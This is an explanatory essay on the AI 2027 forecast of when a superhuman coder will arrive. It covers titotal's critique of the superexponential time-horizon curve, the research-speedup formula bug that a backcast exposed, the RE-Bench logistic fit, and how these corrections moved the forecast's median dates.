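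After the update, Lifland's median was February 2029 in the time-horizon method, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2052, and March 2030 in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, with a range from 2026 to 2095. Later corrections moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. The most likely year in the time-horizon method moved from 2026 to 2027, while in the other method 2027 and 2028 were about tied. Lifland stressed that the two methods still gave a roughly 25–40% chance that SC would arrive by the end of 2027. In April the time-horizon method had given about 55%. He said that even a reader who ruled out superexponential growth would get more than 10% from the new version.

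### An unannounced release

Lifland dated the update 7 May, but it reached the website only on 8 June. A note at the top of the page mentioned the revision, but the team did not announce it. titotal had already written most of the critique, so it deals mainly with the April version. On 19 June, in a comment under the critique, Lifland apologised for "quietly updating" the forecast and said an announcement was coming. He added that Kokotajlo and the rest of the team had not yet reviewed the new model in depth or taken it into account in their own views.

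titotal welcomed the uncertainty about the doubling factor and the new graphs showing how much each kind of acceleration mattered, but thought most of the critique still applied. Lifland had not checked the new version against past data, and the appendix left most of the new equations unexplained. For that reason titotal put off a full judgment, while warning that extra complexity often makes a model worse when data are scarce.

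The delayed curve puzzled titotal most. The recent speed-up in METR's data could not support it, because growth in runs with the delayed curve is still exponential in 2025. AI's help with research could not support it either, because the model counts that separately. The only remaining argument was that going from a week to a year is easier than going from an hour to a week, and titotal did not see how this justified a sudden switch at a randomly chosen horizon.

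Lifland answered that the argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. He wrote that going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than going from one day to ten, but that it is less clear that going from one week to ten weeks is much easier. If he is right, acceleration should become more likely as horizons grow, which is what the schedule represents. This is a good reason for some delay, but it doesn't explain why each run should switch abruptly. Lifland wasn't sure he had found the right way to model this and described his approach as what he had come up with "for now".

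The delay only partly addressed Johnson's objection. By default, the schedule begins at whatever starting horizon the user enters, so a quarter of runs would still accelerate immediately from a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. In his appendix, Lifland tells anyone who lowers the starting horizon to extend the schedule manually.

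## The dispute over accelerating growth

The May 2025 update did not settle the most important disagreement, which was whether each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Most of the model's early dates depended on this superexponential growth.

titotal noticed that the forecasters never used what looks like the obvious reason for acceleration, which is that AI speeds up AI research. They couldn't, because the simulation already added AI's help to every run. Even the runs they called exponential therefore accelerate in calendar time, and titotal thought the label misleading. The AI Futures Project later added a note that the label applies before AI's help. The dispute is over whether time horizons would accelerate even if the pace of research stayed constant.

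### Why the curve reaches infinity

If the first doubling takes t months and each later doubling takes d times as long as the one before, the first n doublings take t × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d) months. When d is below 1, d^n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the total never exceeds t/(1 − d). With the April medians, t is 4.5 months and d is 0.9, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months.

titotal rearranged the formula to give the horizon H at any moment. With the April medians, the horizon after m months is

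H = 15 minutes × (1 − m/45)^(−6.58)

The exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 0.9. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. After that the bracket is negative and the formula gives meaningless results. When titotal used Wolfram Alpha to calculate the horizon in 2030, the answer was −2542 − 11372i. The table compares the curve with exponential growth and leaves out AI's help with research.

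| Months from the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 40 | 119 hours | 240 working years |
| 44 | 219 hours | 9 million working years |

The simulation stops extending the horizon at the threshold for a superhuman coder (SC), so the curve's nonsensical values after 45 months don't by themselves make it a bad choice. titotal granted that someone could defend the curve as an approximation over a short period. But Lifland's ten-year threshold is already on the steep part of the curve.

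Neither the starting horizon nor the SC threshold appears in t/(1 − d). The limit depends only on the first doubling time and on d, and small changes in d move it a long way. With a first doubling of 4.5 months:

| d | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | never |
| 0.99 | 68 | 450 |
| 0.95 | 51 | 90 |
| 0.92 | 42 | 56 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 22.5 |

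With a d of 0.99, growth is technically superexponential, but the reductions in doubling time are so small that they have little effect by the time the horizon reaches ten years. titotal thought it was crazy to fix such an influential number at 0.9, with no uncertainty. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that the choice had been crude and that 0.9 had just seemed roughly reasonable.

### Starting from a nanosecond

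titotal pushed Johnson's test to an extreme. Start the curve at one nanosecond, set the SC threshold at a trillion years, keep the other inputs the same, and SC still arrives before the end of 2029. An AI that can barely do anything is then about as close to SC as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The AI Futures Project answered in December 2025 that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. If growth is superexponential because long tasks are easier to extend than short ones, the doubling time depends on how capable the AI is, not on the date. An AI with a 15-minute horizon doubles it in 4.5 months, so a much weaker AI must take longer. Making both changes shifts the whole curve to the right.

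The project illustrated this with a starting horizon of one millisecond, about 20 doublings below 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, working backwards from 15 minutes gives a first doubling of three years and an infinite horizon after about 30 years. Starting from Johnson's 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after more than 160 years.

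This is a good answer about how to use the curve, and it removes the absurd result. It doesn't excuse the April program, which took the horizon and the doubling time as separate inputs with no indication that changing one meant changing the other. The limit also remains very sensitive to the doubling time. The forecasters' 80% range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, puts the limit 25 to 90 months away.

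### The reasons given in April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic originally gave four reasons to expect acceleration, two in their main table and two in footnotes.

One argument for accelerating growth was the recent speed-up in METR's data. titotal replied that the speed-up could equally be a one-time switch to a faster exponential, or a temporary bump like those in charts of Moore's law. Even real acceleration would not favour the forecasters' curve over the many other curves that accelerate.

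By December the AI Futures Project agreed that the speed-up was weak evidence. The doubling time implied by OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, depends on the starting date. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it was about seven months, which matches the old trend. The project calculated about four months from the publication of the forecast on 1 April, but it seems to have counted one month too few, and the correct figure is a little over five. By December, Lifland's median for the doubling time had lengthened from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

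The second reason was that Lifland and Jurkovic thought the step from one-month to two-month tasks is easier for humans than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal found a more precise version of this claim in a graph elsewhere in the AI 2027 material, which suggested that going from a week to a year might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week. That matches the curve, because each of those jumps is between five and six doublings, and 0.9 multiplied by itself that many times is a little over one half.

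titotal doubted the claim for humans and doubted it more for AIs. An amateur can get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from huge numbers of examples, and far fewer examples exist of long projects than of short ones. The forecasters had partly anticipated this, noting that AIs had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning, and that each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length. titotal wanted them to find some actual measurement of difficulty, and they had none.

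The third reason was a mistake. AI companies seemed to be releasing their models sooner after training them. The delay was a rumoured seven months for GPT-4 and one month for xAI's Grok 3. Lifland and Jurkovic argued in a footnote that allowing for this would make the trend look more superexponential. titotal showed that it would probably do the reverse. If a company finishes two models 13 months apart, and releases the first after seven months and the second after one, the releases are only seven months apart. A chart of release dates therefore shows 13 months of progress as if it took seven, and correcting for the shrinking delay makes recent progress look slower. Lifland agreed to drop the argument, and the footnote now includes a note calling it mistaken.

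The other footnote raised the possibility that a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon. Only this argument could justify a curve that reaches infinity, and in April the forecasters weren't willing to endorse it. METR's method measures how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than a human. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, it eventually drops below 80%, so the AI's time horizon is finite. METR's human testers also succeeded less often on longer tasks.

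In December the project conceded that its thinking in April had been underdeveloped and badly presented. It also concluded that Lifland's 45% weight on superexponential growth had been too low, and rebuilt its case on two arguments.

### Horizons relative to humans

Whether an infinite horizon makes sense depends on what the length of a task measures. If it measures the task's intrinsic difficulty, perhaps by the number of steps or subtasks, then some tasks will be too hard for any AI, and an infinite horizon sounds absurd. If it measures how long successful humans take, then an AI has an infinite horizon when it can reliably do any task humans can do, however long they would need.

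The AI Futures Project uses the human-relative reading. METR's method works that way too, and the project knew of no intrinsic measure precise enough to extrapolate. The project also requires the AI to be at least as fast as a typical programmer doing similar work at the company, and to use no more than a matching share of the computing power. An AI attempting a longer task therefore gets more time and computing power.

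An infinite horizon means only that no finite task is too long for the AI. This answers part of the objection from titotal, who had read an infinite horizon as a task that a human could finish only with infinite time, and who thought a human could do a great deal in any finite number of years.

METR's researchers had made the same argument in the paper that introduced time horizons, which the project quotes. An AI that succeeds at least X% of the time on every task human experts can do has an infinite X% horizon. So if anyone ever builds such an AI, time horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point. The project limits this claim to measures based on human time. It expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to rise steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute and never become infinite.

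The argument is weakest where it infers that an AI that is better than humans will succeed 80% of the time. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, gave the example of a kind of task that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that takes that person an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is far better than people in general, yet METR's method would put its 50% horizon below an hour, because METR times only the humans who succeed. Lifland agreed that this was odd and preferred a definition that takes one suitable person and assumes that person always finishes eventually.

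The project considered three ways in which the success rate of a vastly superhuman AI might change as tasks get longer:

- It rises, because longer tasks give the AI more time to recover from mistakes. The horizon is infinite.
- It falls but levels off above 80%. The horizon is again infinite.
- It falls below 80%, but only for extremely long tasks. The horizon is finite and enormous.

It called the last case much less likely than the other two but did not rule it out. To explore this, Lifland imagined human programmers sped up a hundredfold, who could attempt a task 100 times in the time allowed for one attempt. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^100, which exceeds 80% when p is above about 1.6%. For programmers sped up a millionfold, that threshold falls to about 1.6 in a million.

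The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the programmers can tell when they have succeeded. Both assumptions are weakest for long projects. A wrong idea about what the customer wants could ruin all 100 attempts, and a vague ten-year project has no test for success. Still, an AI at least as skilled as people and that much faster would probably have a horizon so long that it hardly matters whether it is infinite.

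### From an eventual asymptote to the next few years

If all of this is true, growth in the time horizon must accelerate sharply at some point. But the forecast depended on that acceleration happening between a horizon of 15 minutes and the superhuman coder (SC) threshold.

Someone can accept that AI will eventually have an infinite horizon and still give superexponential growth no role in the date of SC. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4.5 months until it reaches ten years, and only then does each doubling start to take 10% less time. The horizon becomes infinite after 118 months, as the argument requires, but it passes Lifland's threshold after 73 months, the same as under plain exponential growth.

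The AI Futures Project acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, but its best guess was that the change would be more gradual. Lifland told AXRP that an exponential with a sudden asymptote "seems kind of weird". That hunch is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether growth starts to depart from an exponential at a time horizon of an hour, a month or a century.

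Lifland said that if AIs are becoming better at long tasks in particular, METR's fitted curves should fall more gradually with task length from one generation of models to the next. He added that this might not be happening yet.

A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog raised a different objection to the argument: a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than what one person could achieve in a lifetime, which is finite. Forty years of work is 80,000 hours, and a horizon growing exponentially, doubling every 4.5 months, would reach that in just under seven years. This shows that AI could pass any individual programmer without an asymptote. It doesn't refute the December argument, which concerns an AI that beats humans on projects of every length, including those that would take one person thousands of years.

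The project also had a fallback argument for superexponential growth in case a superintelligent AI's horizon turns out to be finite. The forecasters would use some other method to forecast how much effective compute superintelligence requires, then guess its horizon, perhaps a million years. If no exponential trend that fits the past could reach that horizon with that much compute, growth must be superexponential. The strength of this argument depends on when one expects superintelligence. Going from 15 minutes to a million working years takes 33 doublings, or about 12 years at 4.5 months each and 19 years at seven. A forecast of superintelligence in 2030 therefore requires acceleration, either in the horizon trend itself or from AI's help with research, but a forecast of 2045 does not.

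### Skills that carry over to longer tasks

The other argument does concern the task lengths that matter for the forecast. For simplicity, the AI Futures Project divided the skills behind any task into specialised knowledge and long-horizon agency. Long-horizon agency includes making and revising plans, breaking a job into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. In a project that takes months, a person splits the work into subtasks, tries one, and then moves on, tries again or revises the plan. Many of the subtasks need the same treatment, so the person uses the same skills repeatedly.

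Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly means learning many unrelated facts and tricks, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly means planning and correcting mistakes a little better. These few skills help with every long task, and with many steps within each one, so a small improvement in them should raise success on all long tasks. The project concluded that doublings should get easier as they come to depend more on these skills.

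This gives a reason for acceleration to begin well before infinity. Its weakness is that if AIs improve only slowly at the shared skills of planning and self-correction, they will be stuck on all long tasks at once. An AI safety researcher made a related point under the project's reply, guessing that superintelligence would more likely than not require at least one more breakthrough because the basic limits on long-term agency hadn't changed. The argument shows that better agency would help with many tasks, but not how much effective compute it would take to achieve.

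The available measurements don't help much, because METR's tasks are too short to test a claim about months and years. Nguyen and Fithian did find that difficulty rises faster above 30 minutes than just below it, which is the reverse of what steady acceleration would need.

Near the far end of the curve, the April medians take the horizon from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without AI's help with research. titotal later asked what could cause such a jump, since a company's computing power, data and staff barely change in that time. A person can learn on the job during a very long project, but titotal thought an AI would need new training, which takes longer than five weeks. This objection is serious for anyone who takes the curve literally near its limit, but it is weaker at the ten-year threshold, where a doubling still takes about 25 days.

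### How Lifland chose a new value for d

For the new model, Lifland tried to work out d from his own sense of how hard different tasks are. He first estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, then checked what his estimates implied for the curve.

He compared the jump from one to four hours with the jump from one to four weeks and got a d of about 0.93. The second jump starts a little over five doublings later in working time, so he was in effect judging it about two-thirds as hard as the first. He also compared the jump from one to four weeks with the jump from one to four years and got a d of about 0.7, which makes the later jump less than a seventh as hard. From his own coding experience, he expected substantial acceleration to begin at task lengths between weeks and months.

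No single value of d matches both answers. Lifland tried other formulas but found none that was about as simple and fit his intuitions better, so he kept the old one and set the median at 0.92. He rejected 0.7 because it fits past data poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. The compromise predicts slower growth overall than his intuitions do. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a curve that uses 0.93 up to one week and 0.7 after that reaches ten years in about 35 months, compared with 42 months for a constant 0.92.

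Estimating blind was a good precaution because it kept Lifland from adjusting the difficulties to get a date he liked, but it couldn't make the estimates reliable. They are one programmer's impressions, some about projects that would take far longer than anyone's career. Lifland said they were not strong evidence, and he used them because he had little else.

In the new model, d applies to effective compute instead of time, so each doubling of the horizon needs d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Lifland told AXRP that by 2026 he put about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide spread of values for d, and 10% on exponential or subexponential growth. His medians had still become later, mainly because the new model handled AI's help with research differently, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

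### Many curves through the same points

titotal's more basic objection was that the data cannot choose between curves. To show this, titotal fitted two of them to METR's 11 data points. One was the forecasters' own superexponential formula, with a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling. The other was a curve that titotal called "quadexp":

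H = 9.5 minutes × 2^(0.1t² + 2.17t)

Here t is in years. On this curve the horizon doubles every five and a half months at first and about every four months after five years. Its growth accelerates forever, but the horizon is finite at every date.

Both curves have three adjustable numbers, and titotal found the difference in fit negligible. Both fitted the data better than the curves the forecasters had used. But by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal concluded that if curves with three adjustable numbers can produce such different forecasts, 11 data points cannot support a model with six or nine, and sided with METR's researchers, who had fitted nothing more complicated than an exponential.

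Lifland answered in June that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary, but that quadexp felt less plausible to him if growth was superexponential at all. By December he had a firmer reason, because he now wanted a curve that becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute, and quadexp doesn't. That requirement rules out quadexp as a description of the whole future, but it could still be the better description up to a horizon of ten years, the part that determines when SC arrives.

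titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to justify it, and worked out when each would reach the two forecasters' SC thresholds.

| Curve | The story behind it | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time, and the earliest data points don't count | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's median inputs, with AI's help included | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
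| New normal | The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues as an exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp | Growth speeds up gradually, as in the fit to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Companies use up the recent gains and progress levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of the curves and did not consider them equally likely. Several fit only if one accepts an argument for ignoring part of the data, and the 10-hour ceiling in the last one is arbitrary. They do show how much the answer depends on the story. On any one curve, switching between the two forecasters' thresholds changes the date by four years at most. Changing the curve moves it from 2026 to never.

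The two fastest curves already look wrong. At the time of Lifland's 2026 interview with AXRP, METR's latest 50% time horizon was about 14 hours, and 80% horizons are several times shorter.

The AI Futures Project fully accepted titotal's point that many curves fit the past data, and wrote that the passage demonstrating it "would have been very at home on our own blog". But titotal wanted strong evidence before anyone relied on one narrow set of curves, while the project thought that forecasters should still make their best guess about which curves are likely, using arguments as well as data.

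Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could put the asymptote in 2045 and have just as good a case. Lifland said this problem was unavoidable until people agree on a trend and how to extend it, and that the shape of the superexponential curve was very hard to set. One way to lessen the problem is to rely less on time horizons. The forecasters began to do this in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by also extrapolating coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help. They expected the choice between exponential and superexponential growth to matter much less for coding uplift.

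## The speedup bug and the test against past data

Using a backcast, titotal found an outright mistake in the step that allows for AI's help with research. A backcast runs a forecasting model backwards to see whether it reproduces the past.

### Running the simulation backwards

The April program set the research speedup with a simple formula. If m is the speedup at the start, M is the speedup when a superhuman coder (SC) arrives, and x is the fraction of the required progress already made, the speedup is

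m × (M / m)^x

With Lifland's medians, the speedup starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. The program averaged it with a speedup of 1 for computing power and advanced one day at a time, so the first day added 1.05 days of progress at the 2024 pace and each later day added slightly more.

The procedure isn't tied to 2025, so it can also be run backward. titotal did this by making the time steps negative, so that each day took progress away and x fell below zero. This seems a fair test, because someone who ran the model in 2022 should have got the same answer about how fast research was going in 2022 compared with 2025.

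With Jurkovic's median inputs, the research speedup for 2022 came out at about 0.6 under both exponential and superexponential growth. Taken literally, this would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down in 2022. The factor could instead be read as comparing each year with 2024, which would make values slightly below 1 reasonable, but Jurkovic's estimate of a 3–30% gain from AI tools would then put 2022 between 0.77 and 0.97, still above 0.6. In titotal's backcast, AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022.

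That comparison understates the mismatch. titotal's graph shows the overall pace, which cannot fall below 0.5 because the computing half stays at 1, but Jurkovic estimated only algorithmic progress. For that half, the formula gives about 0.25 to 0.4 at the start of 2022, so algorithmic research would have become three or four times as fast in three years.

titotal guessed that the forecasters had set the present value to 1.1 to match Jurkovic's estimate and assumed that this was enough. It wasn't, because the formula also determines how quickly the speedup shrinks as one goes back in time. titotal worked out that to have a speedup of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the same formula would need a speedup of just 1.17 when SC arrives. Something was wrong with the formula itself.

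### The misplaced 1

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project agreed. Lifland had meant to apply the formula to the part of the speedup above 1, and then add the 1 back:

1 + (m − 1) × ((M − 1) / (m − 1))^x

Halfway to SC, where x is one half, the published formula takes the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The intended formula takes the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, which is 0.87, and adds 1 to get 1.87. The table compares the two formulas at other points, again using Lifland's medians.

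| Share of the required progress made | Speedup in the published code | Intended speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both versions start and end at the same values, so checking the inputs would not have revealed the problem. Between those points, the published code made the speedup from AI far too large too early.

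The intended formula rests on Lifland's intuition that going from an X% speedup to a 2X% speedup is about equally hard for every X. Going from 10% to 750% takes a little over six doublings. Going back in time, the 10% shrinks to 5%, then to 2.5%, and the total speed multiplier approaches 1 without falling below it. In the published formula, the work that humans would do without AI shrinks too. If SC requires 60 months of progress, roughly the median, the multiplier drops below 1 less than three months before the starting date.

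The project's best evidence for Lifland's account is that the original program stored each speedup as the amount above 1, so 1.1 appears as 0.1. The project argued that this would have been strange if Lifland had not meant to interpolate between those amounts. But the reason could also have been to keep sampled speedups from falling below 1. The program drew these inputs from lognormal distributions, which only produce positive numbers, so adding 1 to each draw guarantees this. The mistake was to add the 1 before interpolating instead of after.

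*Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the forecast without the later edits, describes a rate of progress that "goes up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate". This description fits the published code at least as well as it fits the intended formula. The project conceded that its write-ups were too imprecise to show what Lifland had intended, and has since added the intended formula to the forecast. Lifland took responsibility for not catching what the project called a fairly simple bug.

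The correction is the same size whether the speedup bug was a slip in the code or a badly chosen formula, though the difference may matter to readers when they judge the forecasters.

The starting value of 1.1 had a smaller problem. It compares early 2025 with a world without AI assistance, but the program applied it to the pace of 2024, when AI was already helping a little. The project later estimated the speedup during 2024 at roughly 1.03 to 1.08, so the increase since then was less than 10%. Correcting this too would add only about a month to a run with Lifland's medians.

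### Checking the corrected speedup

The project then repeated titotal's test with the intended formula. Before looking at the result, it collected six people's estimates of how much past AI models had sped up research, with GPT-2's speedup fixed at 1. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three scholars from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their combined estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.09. The project used this as the starting point and assumed a speedup of 8.5 after 60 months of progress.

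The project judged the backcast to be within the margin of error of the six people's estimates, though it did not match them exactly. For GPT-3, from 2020, the six had estimated 1.0008, and the intended formula gives about 1.001.

The fix removes the absurdity that titotal found, but the agreement is weak evidence for the formula. Any curve that passes through 1.09 in 2025 and flattens toward 1 in the past will roughly agree with people who think the early models hardly helped. The project acknowledged that nobody has measurements of the true speedup to compare the formula with.

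The project also fitted the curve to the estimates for GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended it forward by 60 months of progress, and thought the result looked pretty good for such a simple method. If progress went at a constant pace between the two models, the curve reaches a speedup of about 14. With an estimate of 1.002 for GPT-3 instead of 1.0008, it would reach only about 6. Nobody can tell by intuition whether GPT-3 made AI researchers 0.08% or 0.2% faster, so these estimates of the past barely constrain the speedup at SC.

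### Time horizons before and after the fix

METR's time horizons are a better test because they are at least measurements. The speedup affects them too, since slower research makes each doubling take longer.

titotal plotted the published model's time horizons back to the first models in METR's data, using Jurkovic's medians. The superexponential curve didn't match the data at all, and the exponential one came closer without fitting well. titotal supposed that most of the real data would still lie within the forecasters' 80% ranges, but objected that real data shouldn't be an edge case of a model. The project repeated the exercise with Lifland's inputs and with typical runs from the full simulation. Its exponential curve fitted considerably better than titotal's and its superexponential curve slightly worse, so the overall picture was similar.

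The exponential curve should have missed the older data badly, because its doubling time is 4.5 months and METR's long-run figure is seven. It came close only because of the bug. When the overall pace drops to 0.6, a doubling that should take 4.5 months takes 7.5, which happens to be near the historical rate. On the superexponential curve, the earlier doublings were already slower, and the bug slowed them further.

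GPT-3 shows the effect in numbers. METR's data give it an 80% horizon of two seconds. Running the model back to May 2020 with Lifland's median inputs gives the following:

| Kind of growth | Published code | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |

After the fix, the superexponential curve is too high by a factor of two instead of more than six, while the exponential curve is too low by a factor of about sixteen instead of less than three. The project's own graphs show the same reversal. The exponential curve fits the three earliest models much worse than before, though it fits better from 2024 onward, the period its short doubling time mostly reflects.

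The project said that the superexponential curve's good fit was in significant part luck, because nobody had tested it before publication, and that a test would have exposed the bug. One could argue that the fit is stronger evidence for the curve because Lifland chose the 10% reduction per doubling without checking it against the early models, though the starting horizon and the first doubling time came from METR's data. titotal's quadexp curve fits the same data but predicts much slower progress later. The corrected backcast therefore resolves the complaint that the superexponential curve contradicts the past, but gives little reason to prefer it to other accelerating curves.

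The benchmarks-and-gaps method also had trouble matching past data for a reason unrelated to the bug. It starts extrapolating only once AIs saturate RE-Bench, which was about one year away under Jurkovic's median inputs and 1.8 years away under Lifland's. titotal extended the curves backwards from there, without any research speedup. Lifland's superexponential curve was roughly in line with METR's measurements, but the exponential one was nowhere near them. It looked to titotal as if AI progress would freeze for two years and then resume as before.

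The project replied that the comparison was not like for like, because this method measures time horizons against top experts. Converting to METR's scale would raise both curves by a factor of perhaps five. The project said this would improve the superexponential fit for recent models and worsen it for those before 2023, while the exponential fit would remain poor.

### How much a backcast should count

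The project called backcasts a useful exercise but did not want them to constrain the model strongly. It gave several reasons, some better than others.

One doubt is that the early data are unreliable. METR measured the pre-2023 models with a separate set of very short tasks, which the project considered qualitatively different from the rest. The project also thought it implausible that GPT-3 has an 80% horizon of two seconds, since intuitively the figure should be close to zero. This doubt is reasonable, but discounting the earliest models removes both the exponential curve's worst failure and the data that the corrected superexponential curve fits surprisingly well. The project accepted this consequence because its case for superexponential growth by then rested on conceptual arguments.

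Another reason is that trends can change. Someone who thinks progress switched to a faster exponential in 2024 should expect that exponential to miss the data from 2020. titotal didn't object to such a belief, as long as the forecasters stated it openly. But a switch wouldn't explain a bad fit to later data, and it doesn't account for the superexponential curve's misses in the same way. That curve follows one rule throughout, so it can only be tested against past doublings.

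The project also pointed out that METR's trend consists of a few noisy points combined from three different benchmarks. That is true, and it is why a good fit proves little. But the forecast's doubling time was based mainly on the same points, and if they are too weak to count against a curve, they can't justify much confidence in extending one.

None of these reasons applies to the speedup formula. The project had not claimed that AI's effect on research changed abruptly in 2025, and it conceded that the backcast therefore mattered more for the formula. Finding the error also didn't require precise measurement, because a speedup below 1 is wrong regardless of one's view of METR's data.

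A backcast can therefore help find mistakes even when it does little to help choose between models that pass. The December 2025 model starts its simulation in 2012, so its authors can inspect the simulated past in every run.

titotal still wanted more validation against data. In a comment in January 2026, titotal said that METR's plain exponential had held up well for nearly a year while the superexponential prediction had not. That judgment soon needed revising. Starting from o3's 50% horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, seven months per doubling would reach 14 hours only around the start of 2027, but METR had already measured a horizon of about that length when Lifland spoke to AXRP in 2026. Progress had outrun the long-run exponential, although this doesn't reveal whether growth is superexponential or has settled into a faster exponential.

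### The size of the corrections

With Lifland's median speedups, 60 months of progress takes about 39 calendar months under the intended formula, compared with 31 under the published one. The project found that fixing this bug alone moved the full simulation's median for the April time-horizon method nine months later, from August 2027 to about May 2028.

The fix delays slow runs more than fast ones. In the earlier worked example with a ten-year threshold, it adds about ten months to the exponential case and five to the superexponential case.

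The project also reported a much larger correction, which combined every fix and improvement that titotal and Johnson had prompted with a few smaller ones from its own team. Together these moved Lifland's time-horizon median 27 months later, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

According to the figures in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the May update accounts for the first 18 months of that shift and the bug fix for the other nine. In June, titotal noticed that the May version still contained the faulty formula. Lifland replied at the time that he had not looked deeply into the criticism of the speedups and probably would not, partly because it mostly concerned the original version.

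Nine months is the effect of the faulty formula alone, with everything else in the April model unchanged, so it measures how much the error distorted the published result. The 27 months also include changes of judgment, such as making further progress harder as research accumulates and letting superexponential growth begin later. Those parts of the model had not been coded incorrectly, but Lifland came to think other assumptions were better. A forecaster who disagreed could accept the bug fix and reject the other changes.

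Criticism moved this method's answer by 27 months. The coding error did not put the forecast off by more than two years, and the critics' combined effect was more than nine months.

Neither figure measures how much Lifland's all-things-considered forecast changed. The median of that forecast was already 2030 in April, later than even the corrected model's median. The figures also don't measure the difference between the April model and its December successor, which has a different structure.

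The project rightly emphasised that a 30% chance of SC by the end of 2027 is still substantial, which supports the modest claim that 2027 was a plausible year. But the drop from 55% is also large. It changed the forecast for SC by that date from more likely than not to odds of more than two to one against.

The forecasters considered corrections of this size normal, because AI progress is hard to predict and few people have tried to model it. They cited Davidson's earlier model, where fixing the estimates of some key inputs would apparently bring the median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. The example shows that the forecasters' errors were not unusual, but it is also a good reason not to treat the median of any one such model, even a corrected one, as accurate to within a few years.

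## The unused benchmark fit and the published graph

Besides the speedup bug, which changed the model's dates, titotal complained about where published results had come from. Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up of the benchmarks-and-gaps method fit a curve to past RE-Bench scores and extended it to saturation, but the simulation never used that curve. The team also published a graph of rising time horizons on the AI 2027 website. It looked like output from the timelines model, but the model hadn't produced it.

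### Fitting a curve to RE-Bench

To estimate when AIs would saturate RE-Bench by scoring 1.5, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to the record AI score over time. A logistic curve is S-shaped, and scores on many benchmarks have followed one:

score = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the score rises, and m is the date when it reaches half of L.

Early data say very little about L. Long before the midpoint m, the curve is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). If L doubles and m moves later by (log 2)/k, that exponential doesn't change at all. In this invented example, both curves start at about 0.05 and at first double every six months:

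| Years | Score if the ceiling is 1 | Score if the ceiling is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

After a year the curves are less than 0.02 apart, too close to tell apart using a few noisy scores, yet only one will reach 1.5. A fitting program can also adjust k and m, which keeps the curves close for longer. titotal concluded that data can't determine the ceiling until scores have clearly passed the midpoint. With a ceiling of 2.0, the midpoint is 1.0, and the best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6.

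The forecasters therefore chose the ceiling themselves, drawing it from a bell curve centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and fitted only the rest of the logistic curve. This put saturation sometime in 2026, with an 80% range from about early 2026 to early 2027. That range reflected only uncertainty about the ceiling, and Lifland and Jurkovic noted that it didn't represent their real uncertainty. They also mentioned another published extrapolation, in which RE-Bench scores reached only 1.0 in 2027, but thought its data had probably made it too conservative.

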